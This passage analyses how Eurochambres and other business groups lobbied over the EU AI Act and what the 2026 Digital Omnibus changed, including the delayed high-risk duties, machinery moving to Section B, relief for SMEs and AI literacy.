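Across firms of all sizes, 9% said AI cost more than it was worth. Regulation was not one of the reported reasons, though some firms may have had it in mind when they chose data, privacy and ethics as a reason. Large firms chose that reason more often than SMEs. SMEs stand out for seeing no use for AI, and lighter rules would do little to change that.

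Eurostat's questionnaire addresses the law more directly. Firms that have considered AI but do not use it can say that its legal consequences are unclear. The questionnaire gives liability for damage as an example, but liability falls largely under laws other than the AI Act.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of the AI Act. They measure the use of AI, while the Act's heaviest costs fall on firms that develop it, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply when firms answered. A rough international comparison suggests no large effect on use so far. Ferrando and colleagues cite a study that found that about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany used AI, the same share as in the euro area. Of the four, only Germany is subject to the Act. A proper test would compare developers of similar products just inside and just outside the high-risk list, before and after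 the duties begin.

So far, the evidence that the Act stops projects consists of individual cases. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production lines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, looked at what the AI Act would require, and gave up the project. She does not name the company or say what compliance would have cost, so her account does not show whether the rules alone made the camera unprofitable.

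## Why did Eurochambres back a delay, and what did the 2026 amendments change?

Eurochambres was late to join the campaign to delay the AI Act. In December 2024, four months after the Act entered into force, it sent the Commission a list of the EU laws that burdened its members most, which did not include the AI Act.

### The 2024 list and the 2025 scoreboard

Eurochambres presented the list as 60 suggestions, according to BCCI's *Eurochambres input on most burdensome proposals for regulatory reduction*. GZS (2024), the Slovenian chamber of commerce, forwarded the full document to two ministries in Ljubljana and asked them to support it in Brussels. The document has 57 headings, 51 for adopted laws and six for proposals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is listed first. The detailed entries contain no complaints about the AI Act. They mention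 AI only as a tool that could issue A1 certificates within seconds. Workers need these certificates on business trips abroad to prove which country's social security covers them.

Eurochambres said the list was neither exhaustive nor ranked by the weight of each burden. Nobody complained about the AI Act, perhaps because none of its duties applied yet. But the list does include a directive on human rights and environmental checks in supply chains, whose duties were more than two years away. Since chambers were willing to object to laws in advance, the AI Act was probably not among their main worries at the end of 2024.

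Some entries resemble the later case for delaying the Act. Eurochambres complained that batteries had needed a CE mark since August 2024 although some of the specific requirements did not exist yet. It also wanted sustainability reporting postponed so large companies could prepare for the new standards.

On 29 September 2025, Eurochambres published a scoreboard showing that the Commission had addressed only 13% of the group's 60 proposals, or about eight, mainly through packages of amendments known as omnibuses. BCCI's *Eurochambres scoreboard* does not list individual laws, so it is unclear whether Eurochambres had added the AI Act by then.

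Three weeks later, Eurochambres asked the Commission to make laws practical from the start instead of correcting them afterwards. It wanted each new law to have a table of obligations showing whom the law covers and how to comply, Marchal reports in *Eurochambres calls for ambitious ‘roadmap’ for single market*. Such a table would have suited the AI Act, because a firm's duties under it depend on the firm's role and on what its system does.

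### Why the standards matter to small firms

The main argument for delay was that firms would have to comply before they knew exactly how. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no threshold. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps, in four steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard.
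2. Their experts draft it, and the national bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission checks the text against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, authorities must presume that a firm that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

Without a standard, the maker of recruitment software has to decide for itself how much testing for bias is enough, and defend that decision if an authority questions it. A standard lets it run prescribed tests and point to the results. An authority can still find that the product breaks the law, but it has to show why.

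Using a standard is voluntary, so a large company can pay lawyers and engineers to justify its own method instead. It can also send experts to the committees that write the standards. A firm of 50 people with no lawyer usually has to buy advice. EUbusiness reported in November 2025 that SMEunited had responded to the omnibus proposal by arguing that small firms need standards and guidance before they start to comply. Eurochambres has no known statement on AI standards; the closest is its complaint about batteries.

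Harmonised standards can also save some manufacturers the fee for an outside assessor, because some product laws let manufacturers who follow them check their own products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) confirms in its recitals (introductory paragraphs) that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, as they had to cover ten subjects at once and get many national bodies to agree. Existing international standards helped only a little, because they deal mostly with risks to the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the people AI systems affect. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC approved shortcuts, including permission to skip a final vote, and aimed to finish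 by the end of 2026.

In March 2026, Cámara de Comercio de España's *Simplificación* (2026) still forecast the standards for around the end of the year. Even if CEN and CENELEC keep to that date, firms will have at most eleven months before the postponed duties begin in December 2027. The Commission's check of the standards and their citation in the Official Journal will take up part of that time.

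### The pause debate of 2025

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission refused the next day, but on 19 November it proposed a delay as part of the AI omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), the proposal was part of a drive to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for SMEs, before the end of 2029.

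The Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk duties to depend on the standards. Once it confirmed that enough standards or other support existed, the duties would start six months later for the uses in Annex III and twelve months later for products. Even without standards, they would start by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

Eurochambres showed little public interest in the AI omnibus at first. Its posts on the social network Bluesky between 24 November and 23 December 2025 cover the omnibuses on sustainability and the environment, and a delay to the deforestation law, but not the AI omnibus. In one post, on 12 December, Eurochambres (2025) argued that the European Parliament should not call for new laws on AI at work, because the AI Act, the GDPR and labour law already applied. Its advice was to "focus on enforcing existing rules".

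However, the Act's high-risk duties for recruitment and managing workers had not yet started to apply, and three months later Eurochambres signed a request to postpone them. Its two positions are consistent if the GDPR and labour law protect workers well enough in the meantime, but in that case the AI Act adds little to its December argument.

### The joint statement of March 2026

In the joint statement of 12 March 2026, Eurochambres, DIGITALEUROPE and the other signatories complained of double or even triple regulation as well as compliance costs. A maker of machinery, medical devices or radio equipment would have to prove that its AI met both the existing product law and the AI Act, with separate documents and possibly conflicting assessments. They made three requests:

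- **A separate postponement.** The Commission should propose a law that did nothing but delay the deadlines, and the legislators should adopt it quickly. They had done this for sustainability rules in 2025, when the Parliament approved a delay in April that the Commission had proposed in February.
- **A move to Section B.** Sectors that already had product safety laws should move from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that their own laws and authorities would deal with AI.
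- **Alignment with data protection law.** The AI omnibus should keep pace with the digital omnibus, a parallel proposal that would amend the GDPR, and the two sets of rules should fit together better, particularly on the use of data to develop AI.

A month earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) had argued for a separate law. Legislators were under pressure to pass the omnibus quickly because the high-risk duties were due to start in August, and modest amendments in the same text would pass with it before anyone had time to improve them.

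Most of the signatories represent industry or technology companies. The Danish, Slovenian and Croatian chambers signed in their own names, but SMEunited and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance did not sign. The statement cites costs for SMEs, but none of its requests would help small firms in particular. A move to Section B would help small and large medical device makers alike, and the recruitment software firm would only get more time to comply.

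Eurochambres has no known paper of its own on the AI omnibus. The Spanish chamber's report, also from March, gives one member's view and goes into more detail. Cámara de Comercio de España supported later dates and opposed any mechanism that could bring them forward for Annex III systems. It also wanted:

- a grace period of at least 12 months for systems already on the market;
- at least 12 months to prepare for the duty to mark AI-generated content;
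- voluntary rather than compulsory AI literacy;
- permission for firms to decide when a GDPR impact assessment could replace the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

### What the legislators adopted

The legislators kept the delay and the other amendments in one law. They had hoped to agree in late April, but a dispute over Annex I held them up, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal in May and adopted it in June. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

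A separate postponement would have avoided that close finish, but it would also have removed the pressure to settle Annex I. Manufacturers might then have waited much longer for the omnibus's change to machinery.

| Demand | Made by | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk duties | Joint statement, Spanish chamber | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products | Met |
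| A separate law for the delay | Joint statement | One law for the delay and the other amendments | Refused |
| Product sectors moved to Section B | Joint statement | Only machinery moved | Partly met |
| Alignment with data protection law | Joint statement, Spanish chamber | More firms may use sensitive data to detect bias | Partly met |
| No early start for Annex III duties | Spanish chamber | Fixed dates | Met |
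| 12 months to prepare for marking AI content | Spanish chamber | Four months, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Partly met |
| Voluntary AI literacy | Spanish chamber | A weaker duty, but still a duty | Partly met |

As with the 2024 Act, a demand marked as met is not evidence that Eurochambres or the Spanish chamber brought it about.

### The new dates and the objections to them

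The duties for Annex III uses start 16 months later than planned, and those for products 12 months later. The Commission had proposed tying the start dates to the standards, but the legislators set fixed dates. EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, had recommended aligning the deadlines with the availability of standards and the capacity of outside assessors. Firms can plan around a fixed date, which they could not do with one that depends on the standards, but they may again face the duties without standards if that work runs late.

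More than 50 civil society groups objected that weakening or delaying the Act would reduce accountability. When someone applies for a job in early 2027, the Act will not yet require the maker of software that ranks applicants to test it for bias, or the employer to keep the software's logs and disclose its use. Data protection and equality law will still apply, but without logs an applicant will find it harder to prove discrimination.

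The effect can last beyond 2027. If a provider lawfully markets one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Spanish chamber had asked for at least 12 months. This grace period has no general end date, though the 2024 Act requires systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030. The exemption suits makers of machines and devices that stay the same for years, but the recruitment software firm may lose it with its first major update.

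The legislators replied that without standards and national authorities, the original date would have raised costs and put effective enforcement at risk. Answering the EESC, the European Commission (2026) accepted that the delay "must remain clearly limited in time", so that central rules would not stay out of use indefinitely. The omnibus was meant to simplify the Act "without reducing the level of protection". The rules that will eventually apply largely keep that level of protection, but people affected by high-risk systems go without them for another 16 months.

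Firms that prepared for August 2026 also lose from the delay. CEPS estimated that maintaining a quality management system costs €71,400 a year, so 16 extra months cost about €95,000. Competitors that waited avoid this expense, and a second delay would again favour firms that wait. A firm that prepared early can use its documents to reassure customers, but it may have to change its procedures once the standards are final.

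The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite objection, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the omnibus left that problem in place. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her criticism fits the recruitment software firm fairly well, because most of its duties are unchanged and only start later.

### Machinery and other products

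Machinery was the only sector that moved to Section B. Medical devices, radio equipment, toys and lifts stay in Section A. For these products, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties if the product's own law gives equivalent protection, but manufacturers get no relief until the Commission acts. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of rules.

Even machine builders will still have to do most of the compliance work, because the Commission must write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These include logs, monitoring after sale, incident reports and the costly quality management system. A small machine builder will therefore save mainly by dealing with one law instead of two.

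Ståhl and Romani (2026), two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, fear that workers will be less safe in the meantime. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes. The forklift keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. During the transition, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

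The legislators set the 2028 date to avoid a legal gap. If machinery had stayed in Section A, its AI Act duties would have started on the same day, so the wait comes from the general delay rather than from the move. The Machinery Regulation's own safety rules apply from January 2027. But the move adds a risk, because the new requirements depend on the Commission finishing further legislation on time, and the Commission was late with the common rules for sandboxes.

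The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance don't count. Emergency braking sold to prevent collisions should still qualify. But the provider determines the intended purpose, so a provider might try to avoid the duties by describing a similar function as driver assistance. Ståhl and Romani warn that any further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking.

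### Reliefs for small firms, AI literacy and data

The most valuable change for small developers may be that the omnibus lets all SMEs set up a simpler quality management system, which previously only some microenterprises could do. The joint statement did not request this change. The recruitment software firm now qualifies, but how much it saves will depend on which parts of the system the Commission allows firms to simplify.

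Some of the other reliefs for SMEs now also cover small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and stay under set financial limits. Eurochambres made a similar request in its 2024 list. It wanted the EU to raise the SME limit from 250 staff to at least 500, or failing that to create a category for mid-sized firms, because firms that outgrew the SME definition lost access to funding. The omnibus gives such firms some relief under the AI Act but does not change the general definition of an SME.

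The AI literacy duty affects far more businesses because it also covers those that only use AI. The Commission had proposed dropping it and having governments encourage training instead. The legislators kept a weaker version, which requires firms to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The furniture firm must still act, for example by giving its customer service team a short course on the chatbot, but it no longer has to guarantee the result.

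A developer may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health, to find out whether software discriminates. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. In its one notable change on data protection, the omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The Spanish chamber's proposal on impact assessments does not appear in the omnibus's recitals.

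The Commission put its wider changes to the GDPR in the digital omnibus, and the legislators adopted the AI omnibus without waiting for it. Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework* reports that the privacy group noyb called the GDPR proposal "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years". If the legislators had kept the two omnibuses on the same timetable, as the joint statement asked, the privacy dispute could also have delayed the new quality management rules for SMEs.
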